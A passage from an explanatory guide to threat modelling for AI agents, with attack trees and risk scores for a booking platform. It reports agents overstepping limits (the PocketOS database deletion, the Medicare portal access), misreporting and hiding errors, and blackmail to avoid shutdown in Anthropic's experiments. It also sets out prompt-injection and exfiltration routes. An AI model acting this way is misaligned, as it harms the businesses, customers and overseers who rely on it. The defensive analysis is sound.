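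The assessor first assigns each part of the system to a layer, then searches each layer for threats and looks for attacks that cross between layers. The assessor then rates the threats, plans controls, puts them in place and monitors them. Huang gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the container infrastructure and plants data in the agent's store, which corrupts the model's next update. The last step would not work on the booking platform, because the developer doesn't train Claude. An assessor needs to remove threats that don't apply to the system. Even so, working through the layers draws attention to logs and container images, which someone preoccupied with prompt injection could easily forget.

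A MAESTRO entry for the same support email might read:

In a cross-layer data leak involving layers 3 and 2, OpenClaw passes a support email to the model without separating it from the instructions, and the agent takes customer records from the production database and sends them to the attacker.

Schneider raises a stronger objection to STRIDE, that reviewing components separately can miss a chain of events. He imagines a company assistant whose mailbox requires authentication, whose retrieval system filters its inputs and whose tools are on an approved list. Each component passes the review, but an attack like EchoLeak still works. He goes too far in saying that such attacks do not break individual components. In Reddy and Gujral's account of EchoLeak, the link filter missed a format it should have caught, and a trusted service fetched an attacker's address. A careful review could have found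 either flaw, though it might have rated both as minor because neither leaks anything by itself.

Schneider accepts that STRIDE would reveal the attack if the assessor applied it to the whole path, but he recommends starting with paths. The assessor takes one entry point, such as a PDF that the agent will summarise, and follows the attacker's text through the agent's planning, tools and memory, and on to any other agents. The assessor then applies OWASP's labels, and finally uses MAESTRO's layers to check for parts of the system that nobody examined. This order makes sense for agents because the assessor has already drawn the paths on the map.

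Software can help find the ways an agent can be attacked. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scanner called TITO that reads an agent's code and sorts the threats it finds by layer. In a test on a sample agent with five abilities, including running shell commands and querying a database, TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. It traced a user's message through the model to the tools and found no checks along the way. The agent also saved its conversations, so one successful injection could affect every later session.

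The scanner covers only layers 1 to 3, since code doesn't show how an organisation has set up its servers or who reads its logs. Leath and Huang also say that every agent with tool access has critical findings. If so, a critical finding does little to help an organisation judge which of two agents is safer. The scanner recommended 204 mitigations for one moderately complex agent, far more than a small team could consider without another way to rank them.

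### Searching by capability

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework starts from an agent's capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or making a payment. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools as a basis because several search tools may do the same job, while a single tool for a code-hosting site can both read code and change it. Under this framework, the booking platform's exec tool provides at least two capabilities, code execution and the management of files and data, and the second covers the production database.

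The framework's central rule is that every entry in the risk register must join an element, a failure mode and at least one hazard:

- The element is the part of the system where the risk starts. It can be a component, such as the model or the memory, a feature of the design, such as access controls, or a capability.
- The failure mode is agent failure, external manipulation, or the malfunction of a tool or resource.
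- The hazard is the resulting harm. There are nine categories, which range from data breaches to discriminatory content.

Under this rule, the entry for the booking platform would be:

> Instructions hidden in a support email (failure mode: external manipulation) cause the agent to use its file and data management capability (element) to expose other customers' records (hazard: data).

The rule stops a team from entering only "prompt injection" in the register, because that term identifies neither the capability at risk nor the harm. It also requires the team to consider the same capability under each failure mode. For example, replacing "external manipulation" with "agent failure" changes the entry to one about an agent that mistakenly sends a customer another person's records.

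The framework's detailed list has 20 elements, so combining one element, one failure mode and one hazard gives 540 possibilities. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the agent's written instructions. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This makes the register manageable, but a team that followed the advice strictly would leave out a new kind of attack until somebody published it.

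They apply the framework to two hypothetical agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports, and 38 risks in their draft register apply to it. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and keep those that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. This leaves 10 risks, with 17 associated controls. The second agent writes and runs code for people who cannot program. It starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because of its different abilities and partly because its company is more cautious and sets a lower likelihood threshold of 3.

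### Objections to these methods

Khoo and colleagues describe threat modelling with MAESTRO or OWASP's guidance as "highly complex", especially for developers without training in cyber security. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents software to automate the work, cites industry surveys in which organisations skip threat modelling or do it only for their most critical systems. Complexity could explain this, but so could cost and deadlines.

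GovTech's framework makes the developer's part easier. Developers fill in a simple form or checklist with their system's capabilities, risks and controls, and a central team checks it. That team still needs the skill to notice when a developer has overlooked a capability or rated a risk too low. A large public agency can employ such a team, but the solo developer of the booking platform has nobody to check the form and would probably gain more from spending an hour following one hostile email across the map.

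Van hamme and colleagues object that catalogues mainly describe classes of problem without grounding them in a particular deployment. The OWASP entry for the booking platform supports their objection. With "orders" in place of "records", it would fit the retailer's refund agent equally well, and neither business could tell from it which connection to close. The other two entries are more specific, but none of the three mentions the image link in a Telegram reply, which would stay open after the developer restricted outgoing email. The assessor has to get that detail from the map.

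MATRA takes its attack techniques from catalogues published by OWASP, MITRE and similar sources. Its developers acknowledge that its completeness is limited by what the analyst knows and which catalogues the analyst consults. An organisation therefore needs both a list of known attacks and a way to work out where they could occur in its own system.

There is little evidence about how many attacks any of these methods finds. Khoo and colleagues state that their framework has had no empirical evaluation, and that *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, the OWASP guide that accompanies the Top 10, has had no formal evaluation. Huang presents no test of MAESTRO. Leath and Huang report what their scanner found in a sample agent, but those findings don't show what it missed.

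None of them reports how often two assessors agree either, but there are signs that assessors would often differ. Huang's original post puts tool misuse in layer 7. His later post with Leath puts tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and in layer 4 in another. Experts also disagreed about how severe EchoLeak was. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both used the same scoring system and agreed that the attack required no privileges or user action.

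An organisation can roughly estimate how many attacks it has missed by having two people search the same map separately. Suppose the first person finds 20 attacks and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists, so that together they have found 25. The second person found half of the first person's attacks. If the second person's 15 are also about half of all the attacks, there are about 30 in total, and both people missed about five. The estimate assumes that they worked independently and that all the attacks were equally easy to find. Two people who both relied on OWASP's list would tend to overlook the same attacks, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

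## Harm an agent can cause without an attacker

Even if the booking developer could keep every stranger's text away from the agent, so that it followed only the developer's own messages, the agent could still make mistakes when changing the production database, running shell commands or writing to customers. A risk register that listed only hostile outsiders would be almost empty in this case, despite these risks.

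Threat modelling can easily miss harm that an agent causes without an attacker, because it treats the agent as something for an attacker to use. The assessor traces hostile text from an entry point to a harm, and so overlooks paths that involve no hostile text. Many of the resulting controls have the same gap. For example, a filter for injected instructions doesn't help when an agent misinterprets its owner's instructions. An agent that chooses its own steps can cause harm itself, so it belongs in the assessment both as an asset to protect and as a threat source.

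### Four ways an agent can go wrong unaided

An agent can act on a mistake, misread an instruction, or follow the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. It can also knowingly exceed its authorisation or misreport what it did. The assessor should consider each of these separately, because a control that prevents one may have no effect on another.

The simplest case is a coding error that the agent executes. Suppose a developer asks the agent to correct the bookings affected by a clock change, and its query moves all 50,000 bookings by an hour instead of only those after the change. A programmer might make the same mistake, but would probably test the query on a copy of the database or show it to a colleague first. The agent writes and runs the query within seconds, so nobody has time to notice the bug. Van hamme and colleagues include a mistaken database update among the harms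 they score.

An agent can also cause harm through factual errors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a model may invent a plausible answer when it lacks the knowledge. They also warn that an agent with access to documents may still rely on what the model learned in training, often without indicating it. The retailer's refund agent could look up an order correctly and then apply a 60-day returns period when the shop allows 30. The log would show the lookup but might not show the source of the 60-day figure.

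An agent that misreads an instruction may carry out the wrong task without error. If the developer writes "clear Friday for Harbour Studio", meaning that it should take no new bookings, the agent might cancel the studio's eleven existing bookings and email the customers. Checking the query for bugs would reveal nothing wrong. The developer could catch the mistake only by seeing the agent's plan before it acted. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent instructed to send no messages also withheld an internal safety alert, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*.

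Specification gaming means achieving a goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. If updates required one ten-minute reboot a month, disabling them would raise uptime from about 99.98% to 100%. The performance report would show a small improvement while the system became easier to attack. The same thing could happen wherever an organisation judges an agent by a single number. If the retailer tells its refund agent to maximise customer satisfaction, the agent could approve every request and pay out the full £20,000 a day that the cap allows without breaking a rule.

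The remaining mechanism is an agent knowingly exceeding its authorisation or misreporting what it did. This is the hardest to define because it seems to require knowing what a model intends. For an assessment, an assessor can treat a breach as knowing if the limit was in the agent's context, and a false report as knowing if it contradicts a record the agent had already read. The assessor can check both against the logs. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability instead of reporting it. On 17 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its systems had hidden errors, invented missing data and uploaded files without the user's permission, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekâ modelleri, iki vakada güvenlik sistemlerini devre dışı bıraktı*.

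### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without stopping to ask. That single call deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

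The disruption lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the deletion wiped out months of data that PocketOS and its customers needed, but another report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says that the story had a happy ending thanks to Railway, so some or all of the loss may have been temporary. Accounts also differ on the date. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post dated 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", while one report gives "Friday, April 25". The 25th was a Saturday, so the 24th is more likely.

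It is also unclear which mechanism caused the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says, in a summary marked as AI-generated, that the agent misinterpreted its task. The first AI Incident Database report calls the deletion unauthorised, which suggests that the agent overstepped. If the agent wrongly believed that the volume contained only staging data, the deletion was an executed error.

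An assessor could have found the danger without knowing which of these would happen, because an agent working in staging had enough access to delete production data, and the same call could destroy the backups. A credential limited to staging would have prevented the deletion in all three cases. Even without one, a backup under a separate account would have made recovery much easier.

### The Medicare portal

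In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that provides figures on Australia's health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

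OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. Emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament show how long the response took.

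| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

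OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

The known harm to data was small, and the information taken has since become public. The political consequences were much larger. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that would require companies to report misaligned behaviour quickly and could fine them. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that it is unclear whether the access broke any Australian law.

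This case is a better example of an agent exceeding its authorisation than the PocketOS deletion, because the agent had already been refused data when it went to the portal. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" does not show whether the agent had been told not to use the portal. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same.

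A harmless task can end in harm to an outsider. An assessor who lists only the assets of the organisation running the agent will miss the risk to other organisations' websites. The assessment of a research agent with open internet access therefore needs to cover those websites, even if the agent cannot touch any of its owner's sensitive data.

### Experiments and tests

Researchers had studied this kind of behaviour before these incidents. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers ran the scenario repeatedly and counted how often each model threatened to reveal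 the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers found that the models could behave harmfully without an attacker telling them to. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's could be enough. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

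Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. A real mailbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages, whereas this one put a secret and a deadline in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was being tested. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often an office agent would blackmail anyone, but the experiments show that a model can use ordinary email access against its own organisation.

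According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has resorted to blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario is now famous, and a developer can train a model to behave well in a known situation without making it reliable in others. Newer tests are closer to everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and misaligned behaviour in realistic work environments.

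OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on some of these points. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision to shelve it is fairly strong evidence that the problem was real. The press reports give no failure rates, so an assessor cannot use them to estimate how likely these failures are.

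GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at completing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. An organisation that compared models only by how many tasks they completed might therefore have preferred the one OpenAI withheld. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the root cause and use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6.

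### Entering the agent in the assessment

The assessor should rate an agent's capability, as they would an attacker's, because a skilled agent can find routes its owner didn't know about. They should also rate the range of its possible effects, as NIST's guide does for accidental threat sources, because a mistake can do as much damage as an attack. The assessor doesn't need to rate the agent's intent, which nobody can measure reliably.

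The map already lists everything the agent can change. For each item, the assessor considers how each of the four mechanisms could lead the agent to change it wrongly, what access the agent would need and what would reveal that this had happened. On the booking platform, this could produce the following entries.

| Mechanism | What the agent might do | Access it needs | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
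| Executed error | Move every booking by an hour | Write access to the bookings table | A count of changed rows, compared with the number expected |
| Misread instruction | Cancel a studio's existing bookings | Permission to cancel bookings and email customers | A plan that the developer sees before the agent acts |
| Specification gaming | Switch off updates to keep the platform running | Control of the server's update settings | A separate check of the date of the last update |
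| Exceeding authorisation or misreporting | Use the production credentials during a staging task, then report that it changed only staging | The settings file and exec | A database log that the agent cannot edit |

The developer can often find the easiest control by looking at the access column. The agent rarely needs to change update settings, so the developer can remove that permission and make the harm in that entry much less likely. The agent needs to cancel some bookings, but the developer could set the database to block any command that cancels more than five without the developer's approval. This would limit the damage from a misread instruction, whatever caused the misreading.

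The last column is only useful if the evidence doesn't come from the agent. An agent that misreports its actions could also write a false summary, and one with access to its own logs could alter them. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. On the booking platform, exec can edit any log on the workstation that the developer's account can edit, so the developer should send a copy elsewhere. The agencies also warn that agents produce large, repetitive logs that are hard to extract useful information from. A short list of forbidden actions that trigger an alert may help more than a complete record that nobody reads.

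The assessor should also compare how quickly the harm happens with how quickly someone would notice it. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so an alert after one minute would have been too late. Only a control that blocked the deletion, or a backup the agent could not reach, would have helped. OpenAI took almost two months to find the improper access to the Medicare portal, and faster detection could at least have led to an earlier warning. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said this had allowed it to notify the New South Wales government of another case of improper access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but it suggests much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

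A complete register entry for the booking platform might read:

> While fixing a fault on the staging server, the agent uses production credentials from the settings file and deletes customer bookings. The database log would reveal the deletion within minutes, but it would be finished in seconds. The controls are separate staging credentials and a daily backup under an account the agent cannot use. The developer owns this risk.

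The entry doesn't distinguish between the agent deleting the bookings by mistake and doing so knowingly, because both controls work in either case. Restoring from a daily backup could still leave up to a day's bookings missing, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

Many organisations already manage insider risk, the risk that someone with legitimate access will cause harm through carelessness, error or malice. Agents pose a similar risk because they too can misuse a valid account, which a firewall does not prevent. In both cases, least privilege, approval by a second person and independent logs can limit the damage. The agencies use the term "insider threat" only for an agent that an attacker has compromised. This is narrower than the usual approach to staff, which also covers an honest employee who deletes the wrong file.

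One weakness of the comparison is that an organisation can run many identical copies of an agent. Suppose two human reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model may misread the same sentence in the same way, so together they might still miss nearly one in ten. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high, but approval by several agents gives much less protection than it appears to if they all use the same model. Copies can also act together in large numbers, as Fortune (2026) reports of a swarm of OpenAI agents that targeted a German wiki.

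A security team watching for insiders may look for people who work at unusual hours or open far more files than usual. An agent may do both every day as part of its job. Agents also work faster than people, so one can finish a destructive action before anyone reads the alert. Controls on agents therefore have to rely more on limits that take effect before the damage occurs, such as a cap on the number of records per command.

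Employers rely on the fear of losing a salary, a reputation or even one's freedom to deter deliberate misconduct, but there is no good reason to expect this to deter a model. In Anthropic's experiments, a threat of replacement could prompt harmful behaviour. An agent also has no debts or resentment over a missed promotion, so managers don't get the warning signs that sometimes precede harm by an employee.

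In other respects an agent is easier to manage than an employee. An organisation can test an agent on the same difficult situation a thousand times before giving it access, which it couldn't do with a job applicant. It can also examine far more of an agent's past behaviour than it could of an employee's. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and had found no similar cases on Australian sites. If a search finds a problem, the organisation can suspend every copy of the agent at once, provided it knows where they all run.

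A company can hold a careless administrator partly responsible and discipline them, but it can't hold an agent responsible in that way. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't compensate a customer whose booking has disappeared. For each risk the agent creates, the register therefore has to name a person with the authority to restrict the agent or switch it off.

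## Tracing a business harm back through an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks a harm down into the steps that must succeed for it to happen. The assessor works backwards from the harm, rather than forwards from an entry point as when following a hostile email across the map. Working backwards puts all the known routes to one harm side by side, so the assessor can see whether a control closes enough of them to matter.

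### A tree for opening a safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Schneier calls a choice between alternatives an OR node, and a set of steps that must all succeed an AND node. For example, to overhear the combination, a thief has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

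The assessor gives each step at the bottom of the tree a value and works upwards. If the value is cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest alternative, and an AND node takes the total cost of its steps. In Schneier's example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would hire thugs to make threats instead.

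*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, credits Salter and colleagues with the name "attack tree" and Mauw and Oostdijk with formally defining the trees in 2005. Assessors had therefore used attack trees on ordinary systems for many years before anyone applied them to AI agents.

### From a harm to the routes that lead to it

MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate on the booking platform, has four stages: system analysis, impact assessment, attack tree construction and risk quantification. System analysis produces a list of assets, which are what the business could lose, and a data flow diagram, which is used later to determine which routes an attacker could actually take.

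Impact assessment begins with a choice of threat sources. The assessor keeps only those with a credible motive and a way to reach the system, which avoids spending time on attackers who would never bother with a small booking platform. Van hamme and colleagues keep four:

- a malicious customer with low technical capability, who can write to the support address
- a competitor with moderate capability, who wants the customer database or the source code
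- an opportunistic outsider with low to moderate capability, who plants text on web pages
- accidents, which have no capability rating

The business owner then rates how bad it would be if each source compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. Low means limited disruption and an easy recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources. High means major disruption or loss, with a recovery that is long or impossible. The owner rates these harms before anyone discusses attack techniques, because they can judge what a week without bookings would cost even if they know nothing about prompt injection.

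Van hamme and colleagues derive nine scenarios from the ratings, each with its own asset and harm. They rate eight as High and one, poisoning of the agent's memory, as Moderate. Each scenario becomes the top of a tree, so any harm left out at this stage gets no tree. Two omissions look like mistakes. They rate deliberate tampering with the workspace files as High, but none of the nine scenarios covers it. They also treat an accidental leak from the customer database as not applicable, although an agent that answers support email could easily send one customer's booking to another.

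The assessor builds each tree in three steps. The harm divides into objectives that must all succeed, each objective into techniques taken from catalogues such as OWASP's, and each technique into attack vectors. An attack vector is one concrete route of attack in one particular system. A simplified tree for the theft of customer data looks like this:

- **Harm:** a malicious customer obtains other customers' records (both objectives must succeed)
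  - **Objective:** redirect the agent
    - Indirect prompt injection: hidden text in an attachment to a support email
  - **Objective:** get the data out
    - Through a tool: curl, or an email from the agent
    - Through the agent's Telegram reply: an image link, or an ordinary link that someone must click

The objectives and techniques would be much the same for the retailer's refund agent, but the vectors depend on the booking platform's design, so the assessor needs the map for the last step.

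### The lookup tables and the rule

The last stage gives each vector a likelihood, based on two judgements. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill the vector requires.

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

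Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite existing controls. It is High if no control applies. A second table combines this likelihood with capability fit.

| Capability fit | Residual success Low | Residual success Moderate | Residual success High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

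Because the two judgements are separate, the assessor can add a control without reconsidering the attacker. The bottom row shows that even an excellent control only reduces the likelihood of an easy attack to Moderate.

The assessor then gives each objective the highest likelihood among its vectors, because an attacker will take the easiest route. The harm itself gets the lowest likelihood among the objectives, because the attacker must achieve all of them. For example, if the agent is easy to redirect but the data is hard to get out, the theft gets a low likelihood.

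In a third table, the score is likelihood multiplied by impact, with Low, Moderate and High counted as 1, 2 and 3.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |

Tables like this have known faults, which the later discussion of risk matrices covers. Van hamme and colleagues report these results for three scenarios, all with High impact.

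| Scenario and threat source | Controls | Agent misbehaves | Harmful step succeeds | Overall likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data (malicious customer) | None | High | High | High | 9 |
| | Container without network | High | High | High | 9 |
| | Container, email allow-list, output sanitisation | High | Low | Low | 3 |
| Disruption of the database (competitor) | None | High | High | High | 9 |
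| | Query limits | High | Low | Low | 3 |
| Records corrupted by a mistaken update (accident) | None | Moderate | High | Moderate | 6 |
| | Read-only database role | Moderate | Low | Low | 3 |

### Theft of customer data

The malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. When the agent reads the attachment, the instructions make it look up other customers' records and send them out, all in a single turn. Nothing on the platform stops the agent from reading the attachment, so the first objective stays at High in every version of the calculation.

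The score therefore depends on the ways data can leave the system. An email allow-list restricts the agent to emailing approved addresses. Output sanitisation removes or rewrites links in the agent's replies that could contain encoded data.

| Exit | No controls | Container | Container and both other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | High | Low | Low |
| Email from the agent | High | High | Low |
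| Image link in a Telegram reply | High | High | Low |
| Ordinary link in a Telegram reply | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Highest | High | High | Low |

The container closes one exit, but the attacker uses another, as Schneier's thief does when bribery becomes too expensive. The highest value in the column is still High, so the score stays at 9. Van hamme and colleagues recommend looking at the full attack surface, meaning every route that remains feasible, as well as the easiest route. The container does reduce that surface, from four exits to three.

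The lookup tables give a starting score of 9 and a final score of 3 only if the capability fit is Moderate. With a residual success of Low, the combined likelihood can be Low only if the fit is Moderate or lower. A Low fit would make the uncontrolled exits Moderate rather than High, and the scenario would then start at 6. For an attacker of low capability, a Moderate fit means that the exits require moderate skill. However, Van hamme and colleagues write that the attack needs "no technical sophistication" beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. If so, the skill required is low and the fit is High. The controls then leave the exits at Moderate, and the score falls only to 6.

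Either rating is defensible. An attacker has to know that Telegram fetches images automatically and how to put data into a link, which is more than most customers know. But a customer can copy the method from a published attack, and the agent itself queries the database and builds the link. The assessor should record the skill rating and the reason for it, because the remaining risk is 3 or 6 depending on that rating.

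The allow-list has a more practical problem, because the attacker in this scenario is a customer and the agent's job is to reply to customers. If the list includes customers' addresses, the agent can send the stolen records to the attacker in an ordinary reply, but without those addresses it can no longer answer support email by itself. The developer could approve each reply before it goes out, or limit the agent's database access to the records of whoever wrote the email. Without one of these controls, the email exit stays rated High, and so does the whole objective.

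The browser is another exit outside the container, and neither the allow-list nor the sanitisation of replies affects the pages it requests. The score would stay at 9 unless the developer also restricted the sites the browser can visit.

### Disruption of the database

A competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer is likely to ask the agent to research. The instruction is to run the query described earlier, which pairs every booking with every other booking. One such query can slow or stop every program that uses the database. The tree includes two other ways to overload the database: running a query that reads an entire table and opening many connections at once.

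The container has no effect here, so Van hamme and colleagues propose limits on the database instead. A timeout stops any query that runs too long. Another check rejects a query before it runs if the database estimates that it will take too much work. A connection limit stops the agent from opening too many connections at once. With these limits in place, they rate all three ways of overloading the database as Low, and the score falls from 9 to 3.

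This result depends on an even more doubtful assumption about skill. A final likelihood of Low requires a Moderate fit between the competitor and the vector. A competitor of moderate capability has a Moderate fit only if overloading the database takes high skill. If it takes low or moderate skill, the fit is High. Any database programmer could write the query, which is a single line. The competitor may not even need to write it, since the instruction could ask the agent in plain English for the heaviest query possible. A rating of low or moderate skill seems more realistic, and with that rating the limits bring the score down to 6.

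A residual success rating of Low is too optimistic if the developer sets the limits up badly. PostgreSQL, the platform's database software, lets a user change the timeout for their own session, so the planted instruction could include a step that turns the timeout off first. The cost check has to run in a separate program that every query passes through, because an agent that can run psql directly could skip it. A limit on connections to the whole server doesn't reserve any for the web application, so the agent could still use them all up. A separate limit on the agent's own database user would prevent this.

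### Records corrupted by a mistaken update

The developer wants the agent to cancel every booking that is more than 90 days old and still unpaid. The agent's query is valid and checks the date, but it leaves out the payment condition. If 30,000 bookings are more than 90 days old and 600 of them are unpaid, the agent cancels 29,400 paid bookings by mistake. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund them, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

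This scenario has no attacker, but the tree has the same shape. The agent has to produce a wrong query, and the query has to change the data. A query with a syntax error would do no harm, nor would a wrong query that only reads data. Van hamme and colleagues replace capability fit with inherent likelihood, the chance that the mistake happens, which they rate as Moderate for a wrong query. They rate the second objective, changing the data, as High because the agent can write to the database without approval. The lower of the two ratings is Moderate, which gives a score of 6.

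The paper gives two conflicting rules for combining an accident's inherent likelihood with residual success. The general method uses the same table as for attacks, where a Moderate inherent likelihood and a High residual success give High, so the scenario would score 9. But a note to this scenario's tree limits the result to the inherent likelihood, which keeps it at Moderate.

The published scores fit if the assessor takes the lower of the two ratings for each objective. A wrong query is then Moderate, and a harmful write is High without controls and Low with a read-only role. This makes more sense for accidents than the combination table does. If one request in ten produces a wrong query and nothing stops it, one request in ten causes harm, and the lack of a control cannot make that figure higher. Under the table, a read-only role would lower the score only from 9 to 6, assuming the inherent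 likelihood of a write going through is High.

The impact rating is also open to question. Van hamme and colleagues rate corruption of the database as High if an attacker causes it and Moderate if it happens by accident. Each scenario takes the highest rating given for any threat source, so the accident is also rated High. If it were rated Moderate, it would score 4 without controls and 2 with a read-only role.

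Taking the highest rating is a cautious way to decide which scenarios to build trees for, but it misleads when the assessor compares the finished scores. A developer who sees a 6 for this accident and a 6 for an attack might spend the same amount on each, even though the owner judged the accident less serious. It may be better to change the rating than the score. Thousands of mistaken cancellations and refunds could well be a major disruption for a small business, in which case the owner should rate accidental corruption as High.

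A read-only role lets the agent look up bookings but not change them, which prevents the mistaken update but also the correct one the developer asked for. Van hamme and colleagues offer an alternative in which the agent runs the update provisionally and the database makes it permanent only after a person confirms it. A developer who expects about 600 cancellations and sees 30,000 would probably not confirm. This safeguard keeps the agent useful, but it works only if the developer reads the number before confirming.

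The read-only role also fails if the agent can find other credentials. An agent that gets a permission error might take the production credentials from the settings file and try again with full access. At PocketOS, Claude Opus 4.6 also responded to a credential problem with an unwelcome attempt to fix it. The developer therefore has to move the old credentials out of the agent's reach before rating the second objective as Low.

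### Filtering the input or limiting the agent

Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the most effective controls are architectural limits on what the agent can do, such as a read-only role or a list of permitted commands. They consider filters for injected instructions less effective because current defences make injection less likely but do not eliminate it.

The rule for combining objectives treats both kinds of control the same, because an attack needs both a misdirected agent and a harmful action, and blocking either is enough. Any difference in the score comes from how well each control works. Suppose the malicious customer's email takes little skill to write, so the capability fit is High. A filter that reduces residual success to Moderate leaves the likelihood at High and the score at 9. A near-perfect filter would lower the score to 6, but it would also have to cover every channel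 through which the attacker can reach the model, since the rating is based on the easiest one.

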